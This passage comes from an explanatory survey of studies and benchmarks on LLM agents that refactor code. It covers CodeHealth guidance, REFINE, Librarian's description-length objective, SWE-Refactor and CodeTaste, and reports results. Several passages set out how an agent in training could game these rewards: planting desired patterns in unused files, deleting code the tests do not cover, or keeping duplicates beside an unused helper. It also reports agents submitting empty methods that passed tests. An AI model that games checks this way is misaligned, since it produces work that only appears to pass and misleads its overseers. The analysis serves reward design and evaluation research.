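| Bumpy Road Ahead | 9,441 | 9,316 | 5,784 |
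| Code Duplication | 7,857 | 8,505 | 7,529 |
| Excess Arguments | 1,080 | 2,823 | 4,825 |
| Primitive Obsession | 2,274 | 3,398 | 6,078 |

The guided agent nearly eliminated very long functions and cut the other complexity smells by 39% to 61%, but cases of excess arguments more than quadrupled and cases of primitive obsession rose by 167%. These changes are connected because code inside a long function can use all of that function's variables, but once an agent moves the code into a new function, it has to pass those variables in. This agent usually passed them one by one, while a careful programmer might group related values into an object or split the function at a different place.

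The code improved, but by less than the drop in complexity smells suggests. The five complexity smells fell by about 20,900, while the two argument smells rose by about 7,500. One tangled function can trigger all five complexity smells, so the drop overstates how many separate problems the agent fixed. The counts also include programs that no longer passed their tests. Even so, many programmers would prefer several short functions with six arguments each to one deeply nested function of 150 lines.

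CodeHealth reported the new smells, and the prompt told the agent to continue until none remained, but the agent often stopped earlier. In one session it left a primitive obsession warning in a file that scored 9.68, reasoning that the smell was inherent in the problem. That was arguably good judgment, but training on the score would discourage it, because any attempt that removed the last warning and still passed the tests would earn a higher reward.

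In C++, the guided agent increased duplication by 60%, from 2,253 cases to 3,614, while the unguided agent left it almost unchanged. Some of the new cases may be repetition that already existed inside long functions and that the tool could detect only after the agent split them, as would happen with the discount function.

### When guidance made things worse

The benefit of guidance depended on the condition of the original file. Hagatulah and colleagues estimated this with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an effective refactoring:

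log-odds = β₀ + β₁·G + β₂·H + β₃·G·H

Here G is 1 for a guided run and 0 for an unguided one, and H is the file's initial CodeHealth. Guidance changes the log-odds by β₁ + β₃·H, which is zero when

H = −β₁ / β₃

For C++, β₁ is −2.229 and β₃ is 0.455, so guidance breaks even at a score of 4.9. The break-even score is 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. Guidance helps above these scores and hurts below them. The model's estimated effect of guidance is a gain of 34 percentage points in C++ at a score of 9, and a loss of 14 points in Python at a score of 6.

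Below the break-even point, the guided agent raised the score more often than the unguided agent almost everywhere, but it also broke more programs. Dividing tangled code correctly is hard, and an agent that makes only superficial changes avoids that difficulty. When guided refactorings of such files passed the tests, they improved the score much more, with a median gain of 3.3 points in C++ compared with 1.3 without guidance.

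The exact break-even points are uncertain because only 479 C++ files, 237 Java files and 10 Python files started below 6. The crashes also distort the C++ estimate, because they affected 13.1% of guided runs on files below 7 and 3.3% of guided runs on files above 7. A stronger model would probably change the break-even points too. The general pattern is more believable than the exact numbers, since it appeared in all three languages and when the researchers modeled the pass rate alone.

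This result is awkward for reward designers because the agent was most likely to raise the score by breaking the program when working on the files that most needed refactoring. A gate would give those attempts no reward, but it would also teach the agent that cautious edits to bad code earn reward more reliably than thorough ones.

### One score as guide and judge

The main weakness of the experiment is that it used CodeHealth both to tell the agent what to fix and to judge whether the fix had worked. The guided agent's higher scores show that it could follow the tool's instructions, but the scores would be much the same if those instructions were poor.

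Hagatulah and colleagues reply to this objection that earlier research had linked CodeHealth to defects and development speed, that RefactoringMiner found the shift to structural edits without using CodeHealth, and that their counts of individual smells show the side effects that an average would hide. They add that they were testing whether an agent can raise the score and where it fails, not whether the score is the right target. For future studies, they recommend guiding the agent with one measure and judging it with another.

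The RefactoringMiner evidence is the strongest of these because it rules out cosmetic edits alone as the reason the agent's scores rose. But it doesn't show that the agent divided the code in sensible places. The smell counts are reported candidly, but they come from the same tool as the score. Nobody asked programmers to compare the two versions of a file or to modify them afterward.

The second of those checks is hard to carry out on contest programs, since few people ever maintain them. The programs have no callers in other files and no history from which to guess what will change next. Their advantage as test material is that their tests only compare printed output with expected output, so a correct refactoring can't fail because of internal details, as it can with some repository tests.

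Borg, one of the three researchers, works at CodeScene and so has an interest in the result. The paper discloses this, and the researchers have published the data, prompts and analysis scripts. The disclosure matters most for the choice of outcome measure, because a favorable result for CodeHealth, measured by CodeHealth itself, is also good publicity for the product.

A guided run used 3.0 to 5.4 times as many tokens as an unguided one. Guidance also took more tokens per effective refactoring: 2.0 times as many in C++, 3.2 in Java and 1.7 in Python. Those tokens could instead be used for best-of-n sampling, which makes several unguided attempts and keeps the best. In C++, five unguided attempts used about as many tokens as one guided run. If their outcomes were independent, at least one would be effective 62% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the guided run. Real attempts tend to fail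 on the same difficult files, so the true figure would be lower, and choosing the best attempt would require the tests and the score. But the experiment does not show whether guidance beats sampling when both use the same number of tokens.

### Stronger models and separate measures

*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) comes closer to separating the metric used to guide the refactoring from those used to judge it, and it tests much stronger models. The system, also called REFINE, runs the static analyzer PMD on a Java file, turns the smells it finds into a plan, has a language model rewrite the file, and then analyzes the result. The researchers applied it to 450 files from 15 open-source projects with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. PMD's smell count was the target, and they also calculated several metrics that the models had not been asked to improve.

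On 150 of the files, REFINE removed all of a file's smells in the median case, while simply prompting the same models to reduce the smells removed 21%. REFINE also added or removed fewer lines, with a median of 14 compared with 65 for the plain prompt. This fits the CodeHealth experiment, in which specific findings also led to fewer changed lines.

The totals for all 450 files show how far the smell reduction carried over to other measures:

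| Change in the total | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | −68% | −73% | −68% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.5% | −21% | −7% |
| LCOM (lower is better) | +3% | −42% | −18% |
| Average method length | −1.5% | −10% | −1.5% |
| Lines of code | −2% | −16% | −3% |
| Maintainability index (higher is better) | −0.4% | +2% | 0% |

All three models removed about the same share of smells, but the only statistically significant improvements on the other measures were Gemini's, in complexity and LCOM. GPT-5.5 removed two thirds of the smells and barely changed the other measures. Waseem and colleagues conclude that reducing a targeted smell count is not the same as improving overall quality. The other metrics are also imperfect measures of quality, and a useful small edit could leave them unchanged.

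Gemini's better numbers may come from deleting code, which lowers total complexity even if the code is needed. Gemini shortened the files by 16%, and in the outputs with fewer smells, it removed 562 methods, compared with 142 for GPT-5.5 and 255 for Opus. In 71 of its 450 outputs, it removed at least one public method, which code in other files may call.

Waseem and colleagues relied on static checks of the refactored files, such as whether public methods and exception handling were still present. They did not compile the files within their projects or run any tests. At least one of the checks looks unreliable, because it gave all three models the same count of outputs that preserved important assertions, exactly 257 of 450. The match is probably an artifact of the check. A reward that added up the metrics in the table would rank Gemini first, but without tests there is no way to tell how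 much of its lead came from deleting code that other files still needed.

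## Librarian: choosing the refactoring that makes code most compressible

Most of the metrics so far count particular features of code, such as branches, shared fields or long functions. Description length instead measures how much information the code as a whole contains for a reader who already knows what code usually looks like. Repeated logic should increase the description length, and moving that logic into a well-chosen shared function should reduce it.

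In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) present Librarian, a refactoring system built around this measure. Librarian takes several related programs and has a language model move the parts they share into a library, a collection of functions that programs can import. It generates several versions and keeps the one with the shortest description length, provided the programs still pass their tests. The researchers also created MiniCode, a benchmark of such merging tasks. They revised the paper in October 2025, changing the benchmark and some conclusions, and summarize the new version on its project page.

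### Measuring code in bits

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment), given the code so far. If the actual next token had probability p, encoding it takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The description length of a program is the total number of bits for its tokens, which equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the whole text.

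Let ρ₁ to ρ_N be the original programs, ρ′₁ to ρ′_N the rewritten ones and L the new library. Librarian looks for the smallest value of

ℓ = −log p(L) + Σₙ −log p(ρ′ₙ | L)

if every rewritten program passes at least as large a share of its tests as the original did, and sets ℓ = ∞ otherwise. The model reads each program directly after the library, so it can anticipate calls to functions it has just seen. The infinite value works as a gate. The revision makes the gate stricter by requiring each program to pass every test that the original passed, so fixing one test no longer makes up for breaking another.

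Suppose that N programs each contain the same 40-bit block of code. Moving the block into the library costs 40 bits plus 15 for a function header, and each program then needs a 20-bit call. The copies cost 40N bits in total, and the shared version costs 55 + 20N:

| Programs using the block | Separate copies | Shared helper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 95 |
| 3 | 120 | 115 |
| 10 | 400 | 255 |

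The helper pays for itself from the third use. A longer block or a simpler call would lower that threshold.

Counting tokens would also reward the helper, but the shortest program is not always the most probable one. Four tokens that each have probability 1/32 take 20 bits to encode in total, while ten tokens that each have probability 1/2 take only 10. Kovačič and colleagues give the example of Perl golf, a game in which players write the shortest possible Perl programs, which are famously incomprehensible.

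Perplexity expresses the same idea per token. It is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so

description length = number of tokens × log₂(perplexity)

*The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) measured perplexity across programming languages. Terse Perl scored high and wordy Java scored low.

### How Librarian searches

Librarian extends *ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024), which has a language model write helper functions for batches of small programs. ReGAL then runs the rewritten programs, repairs helpers that sometimes fail and discards those that mostly fail. Its designers worried most about helpers that fit only one program. For example, a function that draws a small nine-sided polygon is useful in many drawings, but one that draws a snowflake of such polygons may never be useful again.

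ReGAL groups programs by the wording of the problems they solve. Contest problems often hide the method behind a story, so Librarian groups programs by what the code does:

1. A language model describes each program in words, and a clustering algorithm groups programs with similar descriptions. In the contest experiments, Librarian then works on three programs at a time.
2. The model picks out functions already in the library that might help with these three.
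3. It writes K candidate refactorings, each with new library functions and rewritten programs. K was 8 in the contest experiments.
4. Librarian runs the tests and discards candidates that fail the gate. If none remains, it keeps the original code.
5. It selects the remaining candidate with the shortest description length and adds its new functions to the library.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the candidates, and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, supplied the probabilities. This is best-of-n sampling, with candidates ranked by description length. No model is trained on the score, so there is much less pressure to exploit it than in reinforcement learning.

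### Results on contest programs

On ten collections of 30 contest solutions each, Librarian reduced description length to 53% of the original and the number of tokens to 66%. The gate allows but doesn't require rewritten programs to pass more tests than the originals, some of which were faulty. The rewritten programs passed 90.67% of their tests, 6.33 points more than the originals.

Fewer tokens explain only part of the drop in description length. Dividing 0.53 by 0.66 gives 0.80, so the remaining tokens also cost about 20% less each. That could mean that the code became more natural, but results for ordinary coding agents suggest another explanation. These are averages over eight collections:

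| Version | Tokens | Total cyclomatic complexity | Tests passed | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,946 | 238 | 82.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18,157 | 280 | 93.9% | 107% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12,756 | 224 | 84.4% | 77% |
| codex-mini | 13,178 | 238 | 82.0% | 87% |

In all eight collections, the code from OpenAI's codex-mini has the same complexity and pass rate as the original, and 230 to 234 more tokens. That is about eight extra tokens per program, roughly the length of an import line. Codex-mini appears to have cut description length by 13%, but the size of the drop was also nearly constant across collections, although the largest has almost twice as many tokens as the smallest.

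This looks much more like a fixed addition to every file than like refactoring. One possible cause is that any code placed before a program, even a nearly empty library, helps the scoring model predict the kind of text that follows. Description length improved substantially for code that had hardly changed, and some of Librarian's gain per token may have the same cause.

In one collection, Sonnet 3.7 raised the share of tests passed from 54.3% to 88.0%, but it also nearly doubled the number of tokens and increased description length by 44%. Some of the new code presumably fixed the faulty programs. Librarian's objective would still rank this version below the broken original, because the gate does not reward passing additional tests.

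### Repositories

The first version of MiniCode also contains collections of repositories that language models wrote, with about 200 lines each in the small ones and 6,500 in the large ones. Agents had to extract a common library and make every repository use it. They mostly made the code longer, as in these examples:

| Collection | Agent | Lines of code | Total complexity | Description length | Tests passed |
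|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines (small) | Claude Code | 474 → 1,084 | 116 → 341 | 910% | 100% |
| Configuration schemas (small) | Claude Code plans, Codex edits | 949 → 626 | 284 → 207 | 210% | 100% |
| Task scheduler (large) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10,350 → 11,491 | 3,935 → 4,762 | 122% | 80% |
| Personal finance (large) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4,306 → 9,212 | 1,482 → 3,335 | 215% | 63% |

Both Sonnet models increased description length in all ten collections of large repositories, by 22% to 115%. Kovačič and colleagues saw agents write a library, import it and then write the same functions again instead of calling them. Some agents ignored the plan or barely edited anything. The researchers suspect that training on correctness alone causes this, since the original code already passes every test. These agents date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

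In the second row, the code lost a third of its lines, its complexity fell and every test passed, yet its description length more than doubled. The line count covers only program statements, while the language model scores every token, so added comments and documentation could explain the difference. If so, a reader might prefer the refactored version despite its worse score.

For the revision, the researchers replaced these repositories with real code from Hugging Face, a company that publishes widely used machine-learning software. They ran Librarian on ten files from its Transformers library, and Claude Code wrote 15 candidates for each group of five files. Description length fell to 67.2% of the original, and the refactored code passed all the integration tests. A library learned from five of the files also reduced the description length of the other five to 73%. Each candidate took about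 30 minutes to write and test.

This is the strongest evidence that the method works on production code. It is less clear that the result is a better design. Hugging Face has long repeated code across its model files on purpose, so that people can read one model on its own or change it without affecting the others, and description length penalizes that repetition without accounting for these benefits.

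### Comparing description length with other objectives

Kovačič and colleagues also had Librarian rank candidates by token count or cyclomatic complexity on six contest collections. Minimizing description length also lowered the other two measures, but minimizing either of those did not lower description length. The revision repeats the comparison on 15 smaller tasks, adds the maintainability index, and reaches a different conclusion. Minimizing description length or tokens did not steadily improve complexity or the index. The agent results already included a counterexample, in which Sonnet 4 cut description length by 39% on one collection while complexity rose by 17%.

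People's preferences gave description length some support. In the first version, four of the paper's authors compared pairs of refactorings for 19 problems without knowing the scores. Their choices agreed best with description length, followed by token count. However, their instructions told them that reusable functions mattered most and that they should disregard comments. The test therefore measured agreement with the authors' own idea of good design, on very few examples.

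The revision reports a better study, with 14 participants and 129 judgments. People tended to prefer the refactorings with the shortest description length, then those with the fewest tokens, then those with the best maintainability index. Only the preference for description length over the maintainability index was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that a language model's probabilities are a better guide than counting tokens.

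One published pair of candidates shows a strength and a weakness of the ranking. The programs needed a tree that stores numbers bit by bit and finds the best match for a given number. Librarian rejected a version that handled only 30-bit numbers and included a helper, `build_max_beauty_perm`, that is useful for little besides its original problem. The version it selected has more general helpers. But the selected `trie_find_min_xor` also removes the number it finds, and this isn't clear from its name or explained in any documentation. The rejected version documented the same operation and named it `trie_pop_min_xor`, using the standard term "pop" for taking an item out. Anyone who reused the selected function for a simple lookup would unintentionally delete numbers from the tree.

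### Evidence of reuse

A library saves work only if programs use it. In the contest experiments, Librarian's libraries averaged about ten functions and about five calls per function, but 38% of the functions were used only once. In the toy example, a helper used only once takes 75 bits instead of 40.

The revision calls single-use functions "a feature, not a bug", because splitting a program at a natural point can make its text more predictable even if the function is never reused. This is a reasonable view of design, since people write such functions too. But Librarian only chooses among eight candidates, so some of these functions may be there only because o4-mini tends to write them and every candidate contained some.

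GPT-3.5 also solved more unseen tasks when ReGAL used Librarian's ranking to choose the best of five candidate libraries. The share solved rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on simple drawings and from 90.2% to 94.7% on date calculations. This is evidence of practical value, but the programs are tiny, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of ranking by description length from that of having five attempts at a library.

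In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two mathematics systems whose developers had credited learned libraries with higher accuracy. The systems almost never reused a function, and their gains came mainly from correcting their own errors and comparing several answers. In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), they found no direct reuse of LEGO-Prover's learned lemmas and called for comparisons with equal computing budgets. Librarian's call counts show that its functions do get used, at least in the programs it rewrote.

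### Whether predictable code is easier to understand and change

Code that a language model can predict well may also be easier for people to understand. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared model perplexity with programmers' eye movements and brain activity, and found that they tended to indicate confusion at the same places in the code.

The relationship seems to disappear for whole functions. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.18) between the perplexity of 50 Java methods and how poorly people answered questions about them. Perplexity also fell in only 47% of 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand, about what chance would produce. The results varied considerably with the model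 that supplied the probabilities. Perplexity is an average per token, so a change that shortens the code could reduce its description length even if perplexity doesn't fall. But these results undermine the idea that the language model adds a way to measure clarity.

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with CodeHealth, the smell-based score from the previous section, on 5,000 contest programs. The two measures were unrelated, and CodeHealth better predicted whether a model would break a program while refactoring it. Borg and Tornhill both work for CodeScene, which develops CodeHealth.

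The most direct test of Librarian comes from an independent paper, *Super Library Agent* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to groups of eight web applications that an agent had written separately. Description length fell by about 3%, but structural erosion, the share of the code's complexity in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, rose. It went from 0.103 to 0.127 with a single candidate and to 0.135 when Librarian chose among eight candidates. On code that reproduces research papers, Librarian didn't reduce description length.

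Sung and colleagues then had agents make one policy change across each group of web applications, such as stricter checks on contact forms:

| Version | Description length before the change | Lines added for the change | Original behavior passed | New behavior passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate applications | 34,875 | 936 | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Librarian | 33,919 | 522 | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Sung and colleagues' system | 34,195 | 256 | 77.4% | 80.0% |

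With Librarian's library, the agent added far fewer lines but produced software that worked less often. The comparison is not entirely fair, because each separate application had its own agent, while a single agent edited everything in the other two versions. The results also average only nine runs per version. Still, Sung and colleagues' system had a longer description length than Librarian but needed half as many new lines. When Sung and colleagues removed the step that merges duplicates within each application, description length improved slightly, but duplication, erosion and the line count got worse.

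### Description length as a training reward

Kovačič and colleagues suggest using MiniCode for reinforcement learning with compression-based rewards, but no published work appears to have trained a refactoring agent this way. The closest is *Option-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write new code for unfamiliar programming libraries. It builds programs from high-level steps and argues that, of two programs with the same behavior, the one with fewer steps should be more probable. The paper notes that this may not hold during training, when useful steps may be rare. A program with fewer steps is also not necessarily easier to modify.

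Librarian's objective would reward an agent for removing duplication between programs, which most linter rewards don't do. But the agent could also shorten the code by deleting anything the tests don't exercise. A check that rejects negative quantities, a clear error message and a comment explaining an unusual formula all add bits. *LILO* (2023), an earlier library-learning system, has a language model document its functions in a separate step after compression. A reward designer could similarly leave comments out of the score, but that wouldn't protect the input checks.

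The formula can also reward leaving duplicate code in place. In the toy example with ten programs, suppose an agent adds the block to the library as a function that nobody calls and leaves all ten copies where they are. Each copy is now easy to predict because the block is already in the scoring model's context. If a copy now takes 10 bits, the total is 55 + 100 = 155, well below the 255 for the real helper. The actual numbers depend on the model and the code, but the objective doesn't guarantee that a call takes fewer bits than a copy.

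For the same reason, the objective gives little reward for removing duplication within one file. In the discount function from the first section, a model that has read the seasonal rule can predict most of the next two rules, apart from their constants. Merging the three would therefore save far fewer bits than removing the same lines from three separate programs. A duplication detector that ignores constants would be a useful second check on any reward based on compression.

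## CodeTaste: comparing an agent's refactoring with the one developers chose

Developers who restructure their own project know things that a metric can't compute from the code, such as which features they expect to add next, so their past refactorings can serve as reference answers. A benchmark can give an agent the project as it was just before one of these refactorings and compare the agent's refactoring with the developers'. The comparison is easiest when the instructions name the refactoring, because the grader then only has to check that it was done.

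### Checking for a named refactoring

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 tasks in nine open-source Python projects. GPT-4o suggested places to refactor, and experienced programmers wrote the reference solutions, which changed 4.3 files on average, and about six or seven tests per task. The tests parse the edited files instead of running the program, and check that each required change has the right general structure without demanding an exact text match.

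An agent can't pass these tests by leaving the code unchanged. But the tests check structure, not behavior, so code with the right structure can pass even if it crashes.

An agent running on GPT-4 solved 12% of the tasks from vague instructions, 22% from short but complete ones, and 27% from instructions that named the files to edit. A developer with five minutes per task solved 87% from the short, complete instructions. Gautam and colleagues report 76% for a custom agent with "reasoning oversight" on a later poster, so agents have closed much of the gap with the developer.

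*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) checks both structure and behavior. It collects 1,099 refactorings of methods from the histories of 18 Java projects, using automatic tools to exclude commits that also fixed bugs or added features. A submission succeeds if it compiles, passes the project's tests and contains the requested refactoring according to RefactoringMiner.

Each check caught failures that the other missed. Of GPT-4o-mini's attempts, 537 compiled and passed the tests, but 99 of those did not contain the requested refactoring. Another 198 contained the refactoring but did not compile or failed a test. When Xu and colleagues had one copy of the model review another copy's output, some of the remaining failures were empty methods that passed every test.

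GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 39.9% of the tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex, a much stronger agent, succeeded on 75.5% of a sample of 200. It completed 82.6% of the single-step refactorings but only 13 of the 33 that combined two steps, such as extracting a method and then moving it to another class. When it failed, it usually did only part of what the task specified or made a different change. Shi and colleagues consider coordinated changes across many files a harder test, and they left tasks with limited cross-file scope out of their benchmark.

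Xu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission resembled the developers' code, using CodeBLEU, a similarity score based on text, structure and data flow. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest success rate of the nine models in the main comparison, 41.6%, and a CodeBLEU score of 0.584. A small Qwen model scored 0.582 but succeeded on only 0.5% of the tasks. Similarity would be nearly useless as a reward here, perhaps because a refactored method shares most of its text with the original whether or not the refactoring worked.

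These benchmarks test whether an agent can carry out a refactoring that somebody else chose, which is a separate skill from choosing one. In an earlier study, ChatGPT identified 28 of the 180 refactoring opportunities that human experts had selected in a set of Java files.

### Turning a human refactoring into rules

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests both skills on much larger changes. The benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, contains 100 refactorings from 87 open-source repositories in six programming languages. The developers' versions change about 92 files and 2,605 lines on average.

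Two good versions of such a change can differ in thousands of lines, so Thillen and colleagues compare patterns instead of text. They use OpenGrep, a static analyzer that searches code by its structure. For example, a rule that looks for any property read from `theme.colors` also matches code that first stores `theme.colors` in a variable and reads the property later.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rules for each task. It gets the original code and a detailed description of the refactoring, but not the developers' edits, so that it doesn't simply copy their details. A program then counts each rule's matches in both versions of the repository and accepts two kinds of rule:

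- an additive rule, for a desired pattern, must match nowhere in the original and at least once in the developers' version
- a reductive rule, for an undesired pattern, must match at least once in the original and nowhere in the developers' version

The program reports the counts to the agent, which can revise a rejected rule and try again. The program also rejects rules that match almost the same lines as an existing rule.

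Some additive rules enforced arbitrary choices, so Thillen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro remove them for the current version. The average number of rules per task fell from 93 in the first version to 81 on their conference poster. A human expert reviewed 30 additive rules, 19 of which Gemini had kept, and judged five of those 19 too restrictive.

The alignment score combines the rules with a test threshold. To set the threshold, Thillen and colleagues run the tests five times on the original and five times on the developers' version. Let p be the lowest number of passing tests in any of these runs, and f the highest number of failing tests. For an agent's submission,

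PASS = 1 if at least p tests pass and at most f fail, otherwise 0

IFR = (additive rules that match + reductive rules that don't) / all rules

alignment = PASS × IFR

A refactoring must meet the test threshold to count. Under the accepted rules, the original code always has an instruction following rate (IFR) of 0, and the developers' version always has an IFR of 1.

Suppose the developers of the shop in the first section replaced their three copied discounts with one shared function, `apply_discount`. Six reductive rules might match the old comparisons with fixed numbers, two for each discount. Four additive rules might match the new code, one for a function that takes those numbers as inputs and three for the calls to `apply_discount`, one for each discount. The project has 200 tests, and one failed in one of the ten runs, so p = 199 and f = 1.

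| Submission | Desired patterns present | Undesired patterns gone | Tests passed / failed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 200 / 0 | 0 |
| Three separate helpers | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 200 / 0 | 0 |
| Shared function with another name | 1 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 200 / 0 | 0.7 |
| Shared function, loyalty discount kept separate | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 200 / 0 | 0.7 |
| Developers' design, three tests broken | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 197 / 3 | 0 |

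The three helpers score the same as doing nothing, and choosing another name lowers the score as much as making a different design decision about the loyalty discount. The threshold is also slightly loose because it compares totals, so one unreliable test can let an agent break a different test without losing credit.

Each rule is all-or-nothing, which can hide incomplete work. In one task, the developers standardized the names of web page routes across 51 files, while Sonnet 4.5 changed only 43 files and still satisfied every rule. An agent in training could exploit this by putting one example of each desired pattern in a file that nothing uses. It could also satisfy reductive rules by deleting code that the tests don't cover.

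Thillen and colleagues report precision, the share of changed lines that match a rule, but leave it out of the alignment score. Penalizing low precision would be a poor way to discourage pointless edits, because it would also penalize useful refactoring that the rules don't describe. Even the developers' changes have a precision of only 48.5%.

### Executing and choosing

Each task comes in two versions, called tracks. In the Instructed Track, the agent gets a description of about 1,900 characters that specifies the refactoring. In the Open Track, it gets only a phrase of about 38 characters that names an area to improve, such as "Refactor routing system".

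Agents attempted the Open Track in three ways. In direct mode, they started editing immediately. In plan mode, the agent explored the code and wrote a concrete plan, which a fresh run of the same agent then carried out. In the third mode, the agent wrote five plans, and Sonnet 4.5 picked the one closest to the developers' refactoring, whose full description it could read. These are the average alignment scores in the current version of the paper:

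| Model | Instructed | Open, direct | Open, one plan | Open, best of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

On the Instructed Track, most models understood the task better than their scores suggest. Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules on average but passed the test threshold on only 43% of the tasks. It often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, and some of these broke the build. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits and passed the threshold on 76% of the tasks. It cost an average of $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet.

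Without detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 broke fewer programs, passing the threshold on 87% of the tasks, but it also changed much less code, averaging 632 lines compared with 1,978 when it had instructions. In one task, the developers of Mockito, a Java testing library, had split a large package into five and renamed several core classes. Given only "Improve internal organization and naming", both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly fixed typos in class names, and neither satisfied more than 1% of the rules. They satisfied those few rules by coincidence, such as when a renamed field matched one.

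Writing a plan first nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score. Its changes grew to 1,672 lines, and it passed the tests just as often. Planning also seemed to help Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, although both broke more programs. MiniMax's score halved with a plan. The 95% margins of error are wide (±4.0 points for GPT-5.2's direct score and ±5.6 for its score with a plan), so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

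Selecting among five plans raised GPT-5.2's score to 20.6%. On Mockito, it then moved the code into all five packages but did none of the renaming, satisfying 22.5% of the rules. But a user couldn't reproduce this gain directly, because the selector had access to the answer. The result suggests that GPT-5.2 sometimes includes the developers' refactoring among its plans without ranking it first. Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit, apparently because its five alternatives were worse than the single plan it wrote in plan mode. When Thillen and colleagues added that plan to the five, the selector's choices implied a rule score of 21.7%, up from 17.3%.

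The Open Track scores also include tasks that require almost no design judgment. For example, the developers of gqlgen, a library for the Go language, replaced the type `interface{}` everywhere with its newer name, `any`. The instruction "Modernize type declarations across the codebase" nearly specifies this change, and GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule in direct mode. Because the score averages 100 tasks, this one would contribute one percentage point of GPT-5.2's 7.9% if the tests passed.

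These models are no longer current. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on LogicStar's *CodeTaste* site still listed only the five in the table, without newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Current agents would probably do better on the Instructed Track. Their Open Track results are harder to predict, because part of the shortfall there comes from how the benchmark defines success.

### When a different refactoring scores zero

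The main objection to using a human reference answer is that a good refactoring earns nothing if the developers chose a different one. For example, one task from Bytebase, a database tool, had the instruction "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardized the route names in the browser interface, but Sonnet 4.5 reorganized the routing code on the server and scored zero. Both are reasonable readings of the instruction, and the score doesn't show whether Sonnet's version was better than the original code.

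Small differences in convention can also lower a score sharply. In the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud service, the developers replaced a third-party testing library with Python's built-in equivalent. Sonnet made the same replacement in 144 of 178 test files but imported the built-in library directly, whereas the developers imported it through a module of their own. Sonnet satisfied 15.6% of the rules, a score Thillen and colleagues call "a bit harsh". GPT-5.2 satisfied 3.1%, which seems fair because it left all 178 test files unchanged and only added a small file that made the old imports work.

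Arbitrary names explain little of the overall gap. A reductive rule requires only that an old pattern disappear, and GPT-5.2 satisfied 10.3% of these rules in direct mode. Its alignment score was 7.7% in the first version of the paper and 7.9% after the filter removed additive rules. Most of the time, the agents did too little or changed something else. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, though only doing too little is clearly a failure.

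A human baseline, in which a second developer from each project received the same few words, would show how predictable the original choice was. Thillen and colleagues did not collect one, and they acknowledge that they can't predict a realistic upper limit. If other maintainers averaged 25%, GPT-5.2 with a plan would already score more than half as high as they did.

The abstract nevertheless describes *CodeTaste* as "a potential preference signal" for training agents. The argument has some force because maintainers of popular projects considered these refactorings worth a great deal of work, and they knew their software's history and likely future. Thillen and colleagues add that stronger models score higher, which suggests that general training already teaches some human preferences. The evidence for this is limited in direct mode, where only GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 differed in alignment by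 a statistically significant amount, but it is stronger when the agents plan first.

But a commit shows only which option the developers took, not which alternatives they considered or whether later changes became easier. Their choices also depend on the cost of human labor. A team may leave a tangled module alone because untangling it would take a month, while an agent might do it overnight. Training on past commits would teach the agent to leave such modules alone too.

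Open Track success rates are also so low that every attempt in a group would often score zero, and the agent would learn nothing from that group. The Instructed Track is more usable as a reward. It would teach agents to carry out large refactorings completely and safely, but whoever writes the instructions would still make the design decision.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmellBench*, get human reference answers differently. They argue that refactorings in real histories are often spread over several commits and mixed with other work, so they had an agent add code smells to clean code from seven Python projects. This produced 294 tasks, each with the original code as its reference answer. A model judge graded the agents' repairs. The best agent scored 50 out of 100 for removing the smell, while the original code scored 97. Most agents passed more than 80% of the tests. This method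 guarantees a known problem to fix, but undoing another agent's damage may not take the judgment needed for old code that became tangled gradually.

### Design requirements written in advance

A benchmark's designers can decide what good design requires and build a task around that requirement, instead of inferring it from what developers did. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 small C++ projects written for the benchmark. Each comes with an ordinary change request, usually for a new feature, so the benchmark measures whether agents preserve a good structure rather than repair a bad one. Hidden tests check the behavior, and a separate program checks one design requirement that the agent doesn't see.

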